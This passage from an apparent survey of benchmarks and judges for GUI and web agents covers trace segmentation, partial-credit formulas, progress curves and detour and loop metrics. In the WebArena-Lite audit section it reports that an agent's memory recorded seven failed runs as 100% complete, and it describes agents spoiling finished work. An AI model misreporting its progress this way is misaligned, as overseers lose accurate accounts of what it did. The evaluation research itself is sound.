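WebJudge, an existing method, picks out key screenshots and judges them all together. Its accuracy on the longest traces was 75.0%. Only 18.2% of those runs succeeded, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have scored higher, at 81.8%.

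Of the three judges, the plan-first judge comes closest to matching against a task graph, because it writes a list of subtasks and then looks for them in the trace. On the longest traces, most of its errors were accepting failed runs, not rejecting successful runs that took an unusual route, as a rigid plan might. It was wrong about 72.7% of these traces, and rejected successes can explain at most 18.2 percentage points of that, so more than half of these runs were failures that it accepted.

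Zhai and colleagues say the collapse happens because the plan cannot follow unpredictable runs. Another possible reason is that a long trace contains more actions that resemble any given step. If so, PSPA-Bench may have the same problem, because its formula counts a step as complete if a single action anywhere in the trace matches it.

GUIDE instead divides the trace according to what the agent did, in three stages:

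1. **Segmentation.** A model reads the list of actions, without screenshots, and divides it into subtasks, each with a short description.
2. **Diagnosis.** For each subtask, a model looks at its screenshots and the final screen. It returns a verdict of success, partial or fail, and explains any errors and how to fix them.
3. **Summary.** A model reads all the diagnoses and decides whether the whole task succeeded.

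The full system judged 95.8% of the traces correctly, compared with 85.6% for a single simple request. Without segmentation, accuracy fell to 74.1%, so the detailed diagnostic prompt did worse on a whole trace than the simple request did. Replacing the summary with a rule that any unsuccessful subtask fails the task gave 87.4%. That rule marked almost a third of the successful runs as failures, because agents often fail a subtask, recover and finish the job.

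The evidence for the longest traces is limited, though. The percentages are consistent with a group of 44 traces, of which GUIDE would have misjudged 3 and WebJudge 11. Across all 932 traces, GUIDE's errors mostly involved platform-specific rules, such as when an order counts as fully processed. Zhai and colleagues suggest explaining those rules briefly in the prompt.

GUIDE also can't produce a completion ratio by itself. Its subtasks come from the agent's actions, so a step the agent never attempted has no segment. If an agent stops after selecting a restaurant, no segment for the recommended dishes exists to be marked as failed. Someone would still have to match the segments to the task graph, but GUIDE produces only three or four per trace, so this should be easier than matching every tap.

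Nam and colleagues instead have a model list, in text, the evidence visible in a trace's screenshots, and a judge then works from the list. The judge agreed with people on 89% of both the shortest traces and the longest, which had 35 to 50 steps. When the same judge received the screenshots directly, at reduced quality, the figures were 72% and 68%. So the form of the input mattered far more than the length. However, the judge can't use anything the list leaves out. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the list omitted the relevant details, so the judge couldn't confirm the answer.

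OSWorld-Pro's results suggest that dividing the trace may become less necessary. Its best judge came close to human accuracy when given whole traces, which average 55 steps. Zhai and colleagues used an older and smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. The tasks also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difficulty with long traces seems at least partly a limitation of particular models.

### Strict and lenient judges

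Long runs can also contain errors that are easy to overlook. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on such errors. People wrote pairs of very similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one, with a median of 121 steps per recording. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces a run that looks competent but does the wrong thing. In one 115-step example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolors and exports it exactly as instructed.

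The best judge, GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Codex, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid runs) of 80.9% on the 528 hardest cases. Lù and colleagues chose these cases because three other models often got them wrong. The same judge scored 92.6% on the easier cases.

Two judges with similar averages can make very different errors:

| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
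|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools let a judge search the trace and open selected screenshots, but they don't always help. GPT-5.5 fell to 68.6% without tools, while Qwen fell to 70.4% with them.

The difference in strictness between judges can easily exceed a real difference between agents. If an agent truly succeeds on half of a set of tasks like these, GPT-5.5 as the judge would accept 71.8% of the successes and 10% of the failures, and so report a success rate of 41%. Qwen would report 66% for the same runs.

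If the two error rates are known, a simple formula can correct for them. Let r be the reported success rate, v the share of valid runs that the judge accepts, and w the share of invalid runs that it accepts. The true rate is then

(r − w) / (v − w).

For GPT-5.5, this gives (0.409 − 0.10) / (0.718 − 0.10) = 0.5. The same correction works for the share of sub-goals completed, with error rates measured on sub-goals. But the error rates have to be measured on runs like those in the benchmark. AgentHorizon's near misses are much harder to judge than runs where the agent crashes or gets stuck in a loop, so applying its error rates to these ordinary failures would give the wrong answer.

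## Turning completed steps into a score

A judge or a program can settle which steps an agent completed without settling how much they are worth. Take route A of the dining task, the direct keyword search, which is a chain of six steps. An agent opens the app, enters the search page, searches for a restaurant and stops. Depending on the rule, this run scores anywhere from 0.25 to 0.67:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
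|---|---|---|
| Flexible steps only | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Equal weights | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| Final verdict as an extra item | 3/7 | 0.43 |
| Required transitions | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Weights that grow with depth | (1 + 2 + 3)/21 | 0.29 |
| Half reserved for full completion | 0.5 × 3/6 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.25 |

Several of these rules are versions of one formula. Let cᵢ be 1 if the agent completed step i and 0 if it didn't, and let wᵢ be the weight of that step. The score is then

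Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

### What the weights assume

CRAB's completion ratio and PSPA-Bench's main measure, the A-process ratio, give every step the same weight. Opening the app therefore counts as much as choosing the restaurant, though few users would consider the two equally important. But equal weights make the score easy to interpret, since 0.50 means the agent completed half of the listed steps.

OmniBench's coverage rate gives more weight to steps deeper in the graph. Subtask i, at depth dᵢ, has weight dᵢ/Σd. If the first step is at depth 1, the six steps on route A have depths 1 to 6, and the run scores 6/21, or about 0.29. If depth starts at 0, opening the app adds nothing and the score drops to 3/15, or 0.20. Bu and colleagues justify the weights by noting that deeper subtasks have more prerequisites. However, an agent that reaches a deep subtask has already earned credit for its prerequisites,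 so the rule rewards the same progress twice.

On a graph with branches, depth can also be a poor guide to importance. Suppose an agent has two independent jobs: paying an invoice, and finding a template, copying it and renaming the copy. The payment has depth 1 and the template steps have depths 1, 2 and 3, so paying the invoice earns 1/7 of the score and renaming the copy earns 3/7.

Another option is to count arrows instead of nodes. The agent has followed two of the five arrows in Route A. GraceBench, the phone benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, includes required transitions in its completion rate. If a rule counts only arrows, the first step adds nothing to the score, so an agent that opens the app and stops scores zero. Steps with many prerequisites also gain weight. In the car rental graph, three of the six arrows lead to the reservation, so it is worth half of the score. This weighting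 is sensible here only because the most important step also has the most arrows leading to it.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark of 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, reserve half of the score for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

The designers set each checkpoint's points according to its significance. If all six steps on route A carried equal points, completing five would score 0.42 and completing all six would score 1, so the last step is worth 0.58. The stated aim is to reward partial progress while strongly favoring full completion. This seems closer to what a user would want from most tasks, although there is no particular reason to choose a weight of one half over one third or three quarters.

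Averaged over tasks, this score is the midpoint between the success rate and the average share of points earned, so that share can be calculated from the other two numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the paper, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. It must have earned about 48% of the points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it failed.

A milder way to reward finishing is to count the final verdict as one more checklist item. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) does this for agents whose work leaves a text log. If the log supports all nine items on a checklist but the official test rejects the result, the run scores 9/10. The paper's checklists have 4 to 15 items, so failing the official test removes between a fifth and a sixteenth of the full score. The penalty is smallest on the longest lists, where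 agents have the most chances to earn points without finishing.

### Flexible steps

PSPA-Bench's P-process ratio is the share of flexible (preference-dependent) steps that the agent completed. The agent that stopped after its search completed two of the three flexible steps on route A, so it scores higher on personalization than on the task as a whole.

Nie and colleagues tested eleven agents or agent designs. These are the results for four of them on the simplest and most complex tasks:

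| Agent | All steps, simple | Flexible steps, simple | All steps, complex | Flexible steps, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a text description of the screen | 62.5% | 58.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| AppAgent | 65.4% | 59.2% | 37.3% | 40.2% |
| M3A | 68.5% | 62.3% | 46.0% | 40.3% |
| Mobile-Agent E | 69.5% | 62.1% | 46.8% | 43.5% |

The separate ratio for flexible steps helps explain M3A's lead over AppAgent on complex tasks. M3A completed almost nine percentage points more of the steps overall but nearly the same share of the flexible ones, so its lead came from routine steps that are the same for every user.

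The biggest difference in the results came from giving a basic language model a text description of the elements on the screen, which has little to do with personalization. On simple tasks, the model completed 0.2% of the steps without the description and 62.5% with it.

All four agents have lower ratios on complex tasks, but they didn't necessarily complete fewer steps. On route A, the shortest dining instructions cover three steps and the longest cover all six. At its average rates, Mobile-Agent E would complete about 2.1 of three steps (69.5%) and about 2.8 of six (46.8%). Ratios are comparable between tasks of different lengths only if the reader cares about the share of steps completed, not the number.

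Nie and colleagues also use changes in the ratio to measure learning. After practicing on other tasks, Mobile-Agent E, which keeps a lasting memory, improved by 6.7 percentage points on tasks of medium complexity, while M3A, which doesn't, fell by 0.9 points.

### Progress per action

In CRAB, Xu and colleagues divide the completion ratio by the number of actions to get execution efficiency, and by the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to get cost efficiency. Similarly, *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal computer-use agents, divides its partial score by the number of steps the agent took.

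These ratios can favor agents that give up. Assume that each step of route A takes one action:

| Run | Completion ratio | Completion per action |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the app and stops | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| Completes the first three steps and stops | 3/6 | 0.167 |
| Completes the task with no wasted actions | 6/6 | 0.167 |
| Completes the task with one wasted action | 6/6 | 0.143 |

One run has a lower efficiency than the others, and it finished the task. Early steps are often easier than later ones, which makes the problem worse because stopping early then gives the best ratio. Efficiency per action is therefore only useful for comparing runs that got equally far.

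The area under the progress curve avoids this. *SkillGen* (2025), a method for teaching agents domain skills, plots the share of sub-goals completed after each step, measures the area under the line and divides by the number of steps. If the line starts at zero, the perfect run on route A scores 0.50. Wasting one action just after opening the app reduces the score to 0.45, while opening the app and stopping scores 0.08. However, the score is hard to interpret because even a perfect run can score well below 1.

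### Trees with critical steps

Weights can't represent a failure that makes everything else worthless. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 420 browser tasks that mostly involve several websites, handles this with a tree. Its leaves are individual checks, each scored 0 or 1, and every node above them combines the scores of its children. The language model that writes the scoring program also labels each node as critical or non-critical.

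The rule for combining scores has two stages:

1. If any critical child scores less than 1, the parent scores 0.
2. Otherwise, the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none.

Critical children earn nothing themselves unless all the children are critical. They only allow the others to count. This has a large effect on the run that completed three of the six steps:

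| How the six steps are arranged | Score |
|---|---|
| All non-critical | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Entering the search page is critical | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| The three completed steps are critical | 0/3 = 0 |
| Any unfinished step is critical | 0 |
| All non-critical, with the three unfinished steps grouped under one node | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| All non-critical, with the three completed steps grouped under one node | 1/4 = 0.25 |

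The last two rows don't involve critical steps. Grouping three checks under one heading makes them share the weight of a single check, so the layout of the tree implicitly sets the weights. Grouping steps only to keep the list tidy therefore also changes the score.

The gate is still a sensible idea. It would have marked the altered documents in Shi and colleagues' test as failures if the tree included a critical check for the altered number.

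CAP's partial scores and success rates rank agents differently. On 198 tasks, the browser agent Comet had an average partial score of 48.0% and fully completed 6.0% of the tasks, while Manus averaged 23.0% and fully completed 8.0%. People given an hour per task averaged 35.0% and fully completed 10.0%. Manus's lead in success rate is only about four tasks, so Comet's lead in partial score is much more reliable. If the two measures were combined as in TheAgentCompany, Comet would stay ahead of Manus unless full completion had more than about 93% of the weight.

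Comet's output averaged about 104,000 tokens, compared with roughly 3,000 to 8,000 for the other commercial agents. Xu and colleagues suggest that Comet gets the intermediate reasoning right but fails to combine it into a complete answer. Longer responses may also raise the partial score, because the judge looks for checkable statements in them. People wrote the second-longest responses and had the second-highest partial score.

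### Averaging over tasks

*MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over several sessions, gives an explicit formula for combining tasks. It computes the share of subtasks passed in each task and then averages those shares:

PS = (1/N) Σ (subtasks passed in task i / subtasks in task i)

CRAB and PSPA-Bench average in the same way. The alternative is to pool all the sub-goals and divide the total completed by the total number. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that one task has two sub-goals and another has ten:

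| | Short task | Long task | Average by task | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 2 of 2 | 1 of 10 | 55% | 25% |
| Agent Y | 0 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 30% | 50% |

Averaging by task gives the two tasks equal weight, so a sub-goal in the short task counts five times as much as one in the long task. Pooling counts every sub-goal equally, which lets long tasks dominate the score. It also means that whoever writes the steps can increase a task's weight in the benchmark by splitting it into more of them. Averaging by task is the better default because it prevents this, and because it matches the success rate, which counts each task once.

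Pooling has a further problem in PSPA-Bench. The number of steps depends on the route, so two agents could do the same tasks and have different step totals.

*MemoryArena* also has a version of its score that gives partial credit for subtasks with several conditions. For example, an agent that sets one of two required filters gets half the credit for that subtask. This would help with the partly completed steps that were difficult for PSPA-Bench's judge, but someone still has to list the conditions within each step.

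Some steps leave no evidence of whether the agent completed them. Qin and colleagues let their judge abstain on these steps and remove them from the denominator. If the judge confirms three of six steps, sees that one failed and can't decide on the other two, the score is 3/4, or 75%. Counting the undecided steps as incomplete would give 50%. Removing them is fairer to the agent if the evidence is missing because of a gap in the log, but it can raise the score of an agent that leaves little evidence of its failures. Qin and colleagues therefore separately report the amount of evidence behind each score.

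### When an agent undoes a step

The simplest policy for a step that the agent later reverses is to make every mark permanent, as CRAB and OmniBench do.

*AgentBoard* (2024) and *AgentQuest* (2024), both general frameworks for testing language-model agents, differ on whether the progress rate can fall during a run. In *AgentBoard*, it is the highest score the agent has reached so far, so it never falls. *GameWorld* (2026), which tests agents on video games, also keeps the best progress from the whole run, even if the agent fails and the game restarts. In *AgentQuest*, the progress rate can fall on some benchmarks.

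Keeping the highest score an agent reaches can give a different result from permanently marking each step it completes. Suppose a travel site clears the price filter whenever the user changes the dates. An agent that sets the price and then the dates would get credit for both steps under permanent marks, but its highest score would include only one, because the two settings were never in place together. The highest score is the better measure here, since the agent never had a correctly filtered list of results.

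A third policy is to grade only the final state. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* grades its checkpoints after the agent has finished, so a step that the agent completes and then undoes earns nothing. Some earlier steps, such as reading the input files, may leave no trace in the final state. The benchmark credits these checkpoints without direct evidence if the final deliverable is correct. This rule does not help an agent that reads the files and then gets stuck.

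*VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants over long periods, combines several types of weighted check. Some give credit for actions taken when they are due, others enforce limits such as a budget throughout the task, and the rest inspect what the agent leaves behind. This works well for tasks in which timing matters, because a reminder sent on the right day is useful even if the agent deletes it the next week.

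### A progress curve

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, keep the whole history instead of choosing one moment. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on self-contained shopping, forum, software development and map websites. For a task with m sub-goals, progress after step t is

P(t) = (1/m) Σ zₖ(t),

where zₖ(t) is 1 if the evidence shows that sub-goal k is complete after step t, and 0 otherwise. Sub-goals have equal weight unless the task specifies other weights, and missing or ambiguous evidence counts as incomplete. The change from one step to the next is

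Δ(t) = P(t) − P(t − 1).

A negative Δ means the agent has regressed, such as by leaving a correct page or overwriting a valid entry. Gan and colleagues separately track attained progress, the highest value of P so far.

Suppose a task is to create a calendar event with the right title, date and guest, and save it. An agent does this and then spoils it:

| Action | P(t) | Δ(t) | Attained progress |
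|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enters the title | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2. Sets the date | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3. Adds the guest | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4. Saves the event | 1.00 | +0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5. Changes the date to the wrong day and saves | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 6. Declares the task finished | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |

This run would score 100% if completed steps stayed marked as complete, and 75% if only the final state were tested. The lower score better reflects the result, because the user has an event on the wrong day. But the higher score helps diagnose the problem, which is that the agent can create the event but needs to learn when to stop. A benchmark can report both scores without extra work, since they come from the same curve.

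Gan and colleagues also measure overrun, the number of actions an agent takes after it first completes the task, minus one for declaring the task finished. The calendar agent has an overrun of 1.

If a run reaches full progress but the benchmark records a failure, a reviewer checks whether the completed state is still there and whether the agent gave the required final response. If both are true, the benchmark's test was wrong and the run is relabeled a success. Otherwise, the agent completed the work but failed to stop properly, and the run remains a failure. In one borderline case, the agent found a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step. It then issued several badly formatted final actions before exiting correctly, and the record still showed an execution error.

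### What the audit found

The audit covered GPT-5.5 in four configurations, with limits of 15 or 25 actions per task. The model had a running memory in all four, and in two it also had written guidance on how to do similar tasks. Reviewers examined every run that WebArena-Lite's automatic test had marked as failed and found that 47 had succeeded.

| Configuration | Successes, automatic test | Successes after review |
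|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory and guidance, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Memory, 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory and guidance, 25 actions | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The original score missed between 15% and 25% of the real successes in each configuration. Common reasons were correct answers in an unexpected format and valid results followed by an incorrect stop or answer action. The reviewers looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise the success rates. If the automatic test also accepted some bad runs, the true rates are lower than the corrected ones.

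The reviewers gave each of the last configuration's 102 failures a main cause, defined as the earliest mistake that seriously reduced the chance of finishing. In 32 runs, the agent scrolled up and down without finding anything new. In 13 it ran out of actions while still exploring, and in another 13 it answered too soon. Completing the task and then failing to stop was the main cause of at most one failure. Most runs of this sort had probably already been reclassified as successes, since badly formatted endings were a common reason for corrections.

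The reviewers had enough evidence to measure progress in 40 of the failed runs that used all 25 actions. On average, these runs peaked at 56.2% progress. Eight reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%, so stopping earlier wouldn't have made any of them succeed.

The agent's own estimates were much less reliable. In seven of the 102 failed runs, its memory recorded the task as 100% complete. Agents' reports of their progress are therefore a poor substitute for checking sub-goals, even though they are much easier to collect.

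Those reports may still show where progress happens. On average, the agent's estimate rose by 23.6 percentage points after the first action and 19.0 after the second, but only 4.2 after the sixth. Gan and colleagues attribute the early rise to navigation and initial information gathering. If real sub-goals follow a similar pattern, weighting them equally gives a lot of credit for reaching the right page. The evidence is limited, because only 91 of the 165 tasks had usable estimates and each configuration ran once per task.

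### Comparing scores with human ratings

Nie and colleagues ran one agent, M3A, on 25 PSPA-Bench tasks and asked people to rate how much of each task it had completed. They then compared these ratings with their own ratio and with AndroidArena's method of matching a reference path:

| Score | Correlation with people | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| PSPA-Bench's A-process ratio | 0.95 | 0.005 |
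| Reference-path matching | 0.47 | 0.062 |

The typical error, the square root of the last column, is about 7 percentage points for the graph and 25 for the reference path. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 25 tasks. The approximate 95% intervals for the correlations are 0.89 to 0.98 for the graph and 0.09 to 0.73 for the reference path. This is good evidence that allowing several routes makes a completion score more accurate.

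Nie and colleagues also say that almost all of their ratios fall within 5 percentage points of the human ratings. If all did, the mean squared error would be at most 0.0025, half the reported figure, so the ratios for a few tasks must be off by considerably more.

The study used only one agent, so it can't show whether the ratio ranks different agents as people would. It also can't show that users value partial work, because someone could rate a run as 80% complete and still consider it useless. The raters estimated a completion ratio, which is what the formula calculates, so their agreement with it shows that the method counts steps much as people do.

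Bu and colleagues made a similar comparison for OmniBench with a wider range of agents. They sampled 50 runs from all their models, and two trained annotators scored each run for task completion, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers then correlated the average of the two scores with the coverage rate.

A correlation of this kind is little help in choosing the weights. Across the seven possible outcomes on a six-step chain, from zero steps completed to all six, the equal-weight and depth-weight scores have a correlation of 0.97, yet they differ by 21 percentage points for an agent that stops halfway. Human ratings that correlate closely with one score will usually correlate closely with the other. To choose between the two scores, researchers would have to compare the actual values, as Nie and colleagues did with the mean squared error.

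On 96 runs from 12 tasks, Qin and colleagues' checklist scores were closer to human assessments of progress than those of a judge that rated each run as a whole. They also tested whether scores from the log alone could separate runs that passed the official test from runs that failed. Given one of each, the checklist would rank the passing run higher about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 62% for the overall judge and 50% for chance. Even with the checklist, a failed run often scores at least as high as a successful one.

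None of these studies measured what an unfinished task is worth to the person who requested it. One way to measure this would be to give people the machine as the agent left it and time how long they take to finish. The agent that stopped at the search results should score 0.50 if it saves them half the work, and zero if they have to start again.

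## Following the agent from screen to screen

Suppose two agents each complete all six steps of route A in the dining task. One takes six actions. The other opens a coupon page by mistake, taps a coupon, goes back, and finishes in ten actions. Both have a completion ratio of 100% because extra actions don't lower it.

*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores phone agents by dividing each task into sub-goals called "essential states". A flight search on Booking.com has seven, including the right departure city, the right date and a page of results. A language model reads the run a few screens at a time and records every essential state it finds. None of the six agents completed any of the 30 hardest tasks, but they reached between 8.6% and 41.8% of the essential states. The score ignores detours, though, because a state stays recorded however the agent reached it.

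Detours can matter even when the task succeeds. The second agent, for example, might have bought the coupon. And if a company uses agents to test its own app, detours add noise to the performance data the company collects from those runs.

To detect detours, a program needs a map of the screens an agent might reach by mistake. A screen-transition graph is such a map, with screens as nodes and actions as arrows, like ElderBench's merged recordings. *GraceBench* (October 2026), by Zhang and colleagues, uses these graphs to follow agents through ten phone apps, including TikTok and the map app Amap.

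### Mapping an app

An AI agent explores each app while a separate program controls the phone and keeps the records. They repeat three steps:

1. The program waits two seconds for the screen to settle, then saves a screenshot and a text description of the screen's elements.
2. The agent names the screen and proposes actions to try, starting with the app's main functions.
3. The program carries out one action, observes the new screen and adds an arrow to the graph.

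The program doesn't carry out risky actions such as payments, orders and changes to permissions. It can record the button that leads to one, but it stops there. Exploration ends when the agent has covered the main functions and only risky, blocked, duplicate or unimportant actions remain.

The software then merges screens that differ only in changing content, such as recommendations. It keeps screens separate if they have different tabs selected or only one has a pop-up open. Merging reduced 3,265 observations to 2,909 screens, joined by 3,116 arrows. People reviewed every graph.

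These graphs have few arrows for their size, and only 374 screens have more than one recorded way out. Douyin, the app used in 63 of the benchmark's 169 tasks, has 827 screens but only 763 arrows, at least 63 too few to connect them all. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the graphs cover everything the apps can do, but gaps could affect the scores, because a valid route missing from the graph can look like a detour.

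### Labeling each step

For each task, Zhang and colleagues choose a start screen and an end screen, then extract the part of the graph that leads from one to the other. This subgraph includes alternative routes but leaves out detours. The routes for a task cover 5.9 screens on average, or 41.1 counting every screen one action away.

Agents attempt the tasks on real phones, with a limit of 15 actions. After the run, a model compares the screens before and after each action with the graph. It assigns each screen to a node, or to "outside" if no node matches, and gives the action one of four labels:

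- **On path:** the action follows a valid arrow in the task's subgraph.
- **Stagnation:** the action doesn't meaningfully change the screen.
- **Deviation:** the action leaves the subgraph or leads outside the whole graph.
- **Recovery:** the action returns the agent to the subgraph.

The second agent's run might look like this:

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Opens the app | On path |
| 2. Enters the search page | On path |
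| 3. Searches for a restaurant | On path |
| 4. Opens a page of coupons by mistake | Deviation |
| 5. Taps a coupon | Deviation |
| 6. Taps a shortcut back to the results | Recovery |
| 7. Taps a blank part of the screen | Stagnation |
| 8. Selects a restaurant | On path |
| 9. Opens the restaurant's page | On path |
| 10. Checks the recommended dishes | On path |

The model also receives video, because two screenshots can miss a pop-up, an animation or a page that was still loading. GraceBench records the phone's screen continuously and cuts the recording into a clip for each action. The clips address a known source of error for PSPA-Bench's judge, which receives only screenshots.

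### Measuring detours, loops and recovery

GraceBench calculates five main measures of the process from these labels:

- **Completion rate** is the share of the task's required transitions (arrows) that the agent completed.
- **Deviation rate** is the share of actions labeled as deviations, leaving out waiting and declaring the task finished.
- **Loop burden** is the share of actions that belong to loops, calculated only over runs that contain a loop.
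- **Recovery success rate** is the share of departures from the path after which the agent returned.
- **Recovery ability** also takes speed into account. A departure scores 1/n if the agent returns n steps after first leaving the path, and 0 if it never returns. The measure is the average over all departures.

The agent in the example has a completion rate of 100% and a deviation rate of 2/10, or 20%. It left the path at action 4 and returned at action 6, so its recovery ability is 1/2.

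Loop burden measures how bad an agent's loops are, regardless of how many runs contain them. An agent that loops in one run out of a hundred, but spends that whole run looping, has a higher burden than an agent that spends half of every run in loops.

Following screens is more informative than counting repeated actions. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), another phone benchmark, found 1,690 runs that used up their action limit and repeated the same action at least three times in a row. It cautions that not all of these are loops, because repeating an action can be useful if the screen changes. *CURA* (2026), an alarm system for computer-use agents, tested a rule based on repeated sequences of actions, which flagged legitimate work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches. A graph helps avoid flagging legitimate work if it distinguishes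 the screens before and after each useful change. It may not help catch agents that rotate through wrong approaches, since they might not return to the same screens.

### What GraceBench found

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on all 169 tasks, once with a concise instruction that states the goal and once with a detailed one that describes a working path. That gave 3,718 runs. These are the results for five of the models with concise instructions:

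| Model | Success | Completion | Deviation | Loop burden | Recovery ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 62.6% | 18.6% | 47.5% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 66.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 27.5% | 51.5% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 54.4% | 21.4% | 55.1% | 0.72 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 36.4% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 0.60 |

Failed runs were much less orderly than successful ones. With detailed instructions, 65% of the failures contained a loop, compared with 21% of the successes. But 663 of the 1,294 successful runs (51.24%) contained at least one deviation or loop, and in 126 of those the agent looped without ever leaving the path.

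Errors in the labels may inflate the 51.24%. To check for them, human experts reviewed 3,487 steps from 313 runs without seeing the model's labels. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 for deviations and 0.87 for loops. Agreement is good for individual steps, but one wrongly flagged step is enough to count a whole run as unstable. Suppose a fifth of all steps are real deviations and the model makes equally many errors in each direction. With a kappa of 0.80, it would wrongly label about 4% of the other steps as deviations. If those errors were spread at random, about a quarter of faultless seven-step runs would contain a false deviation. Errors probably cluster in confusing runs, so the real effect may be smaller, but the exact share of unstable successes is uncertain.

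Comparisons between models are more reliable. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks into two halves and ranked the models on each half. The rankings by deviation rate had an average correlation of 0.95 with detailed instructions and 0.92 with concise ones. For recovery ability, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.85.

### Why the best agent seems worst at recovering

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate and the lowest recovery ability with both types of instruction. With detailed instructions, it returned to the path after 56% of its departures. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which completed only 17% of the tasks, returned after 82% of its departures.

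This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is bad at correcting mistakes. A weak agent may often tap the wrong icon, which it can fix by going back. A stronger agent makes fewer of these slips, so a larger share of its departures may come from confusion about the task. Zhang and colleagues caution that their scores don't control for the difficulty of the errors.

Routes missing from the graph could also lower the recovery score, though this is an inference. If GPT-5.6 Sol takes a valid route that isn't in the graph, the model may label it a deviation. The agent doesn't need to return to the recorded path, so its recovery score drops even if it completes the task.

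A fairer test would start every agent from the same mistake. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,216 test cases on desktop computers. The system replays a recorded error and up to five of the actions that followed it, then hands over to the agent being tested. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the error, but 33.5% when it took over five steps later.

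Even this test doesn't isolate recovery, because the agent also has to finish the rest of the task. GPT-5.1 alone completed 23.4% of the tasks when it took over immediately, and 55.8% when paired with a smaller model, Jedi-7B. It detected the error about equally often in both cases (33.9% and 34.6%), so most of the improvement probably came from carrying out actions better.

Agents that return to the path quickly seem to succeed more often. In GraceBench, Zhang and colleagues compared runs on the same task that left the path at a similar point after similar progress. Agents that returned within three actions succeeded 25.9% of the time, and the others 12.8%. The errors may still have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't show that returning quickly caused the success.

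### How success can exceed completion

With concise instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol has a success rate of 63.91% and an average completion rate of 62.61%. As with AndroidArena's ratio, an average below the success rate means that some successful runs scored less than 100% on completion. If the 61 failed runs completed a quarter of their transitions on average, the 108 successful runs averaged about 84%.

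Success and completion can diverge because success is judged from a summary of each run, while completion is a count of transitions in the graph. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach its target without completing every reference transition, but they don't identify the cause of this particular gap.

The most likely explanation is that some successful runs skipped transitions marked as required by taking shortcuts or alternative routes. With detailed instructions, which describe one working path, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate but a completion rate of 73.88%. The other models' results also fit this explanation. In 426 cases, a model succeeded at the same task with both types of instructions, and its completion rate was on average 5.9 percentage points lower with the concise instructions, so at least some successful runs were missing required transitions.

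GPT-5.5's successful runs were probably missing transitions too, although its completion rate is slightly higher than its success rate. If all of its successful runs with concise instructions had been complete, its failed runs would have completed only 5% of their transitions on average. That seems too low, because the same calculation gives 25% for UI-TARS, a much weaker agent.

Labeling errors are another possible cause. If the labeling model fails to recognize a screen, it may not credit the transition that led there. The human audit found a kappa of 0.80 for matching steps to the graph, so this must happen sometimes. But these errors should affect both types of instruction. They don't easily explain the 11-point gap in GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate between the two, unless unfamiliar routes are harder to match.

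Some runs could also have been wrongly labeled as successes. The audit covered the step labels, and Zhang and colleagues kept the original success labels without reviewing them again. Watching the videos of GPT-5.6 Sol's successful but incomplete runs would show how much each cause contributes.

GraceBench's completion rate is best read as partly a measure of whether the agent followed the expected path. With concise instructions, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 66.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6%, but this doesn't show that GLM-5.3-Flash made more progress. GraceBench would measure progress better if it marked a transition as required only when every valid route includes it, or if it calculated completion on the route that best matches the run, as PSPA-Bench does.

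A3's essential-state scoring can't produce this anomaly, because a run succeeds only when the judge finds every essential state. But if an agent validly skips one of those states, A3 counts the run as a failure. The disagreement in GraceBench is more useful because it at least shows reviewers which runs to check.

### Replaying a fixed graph in ColorBench

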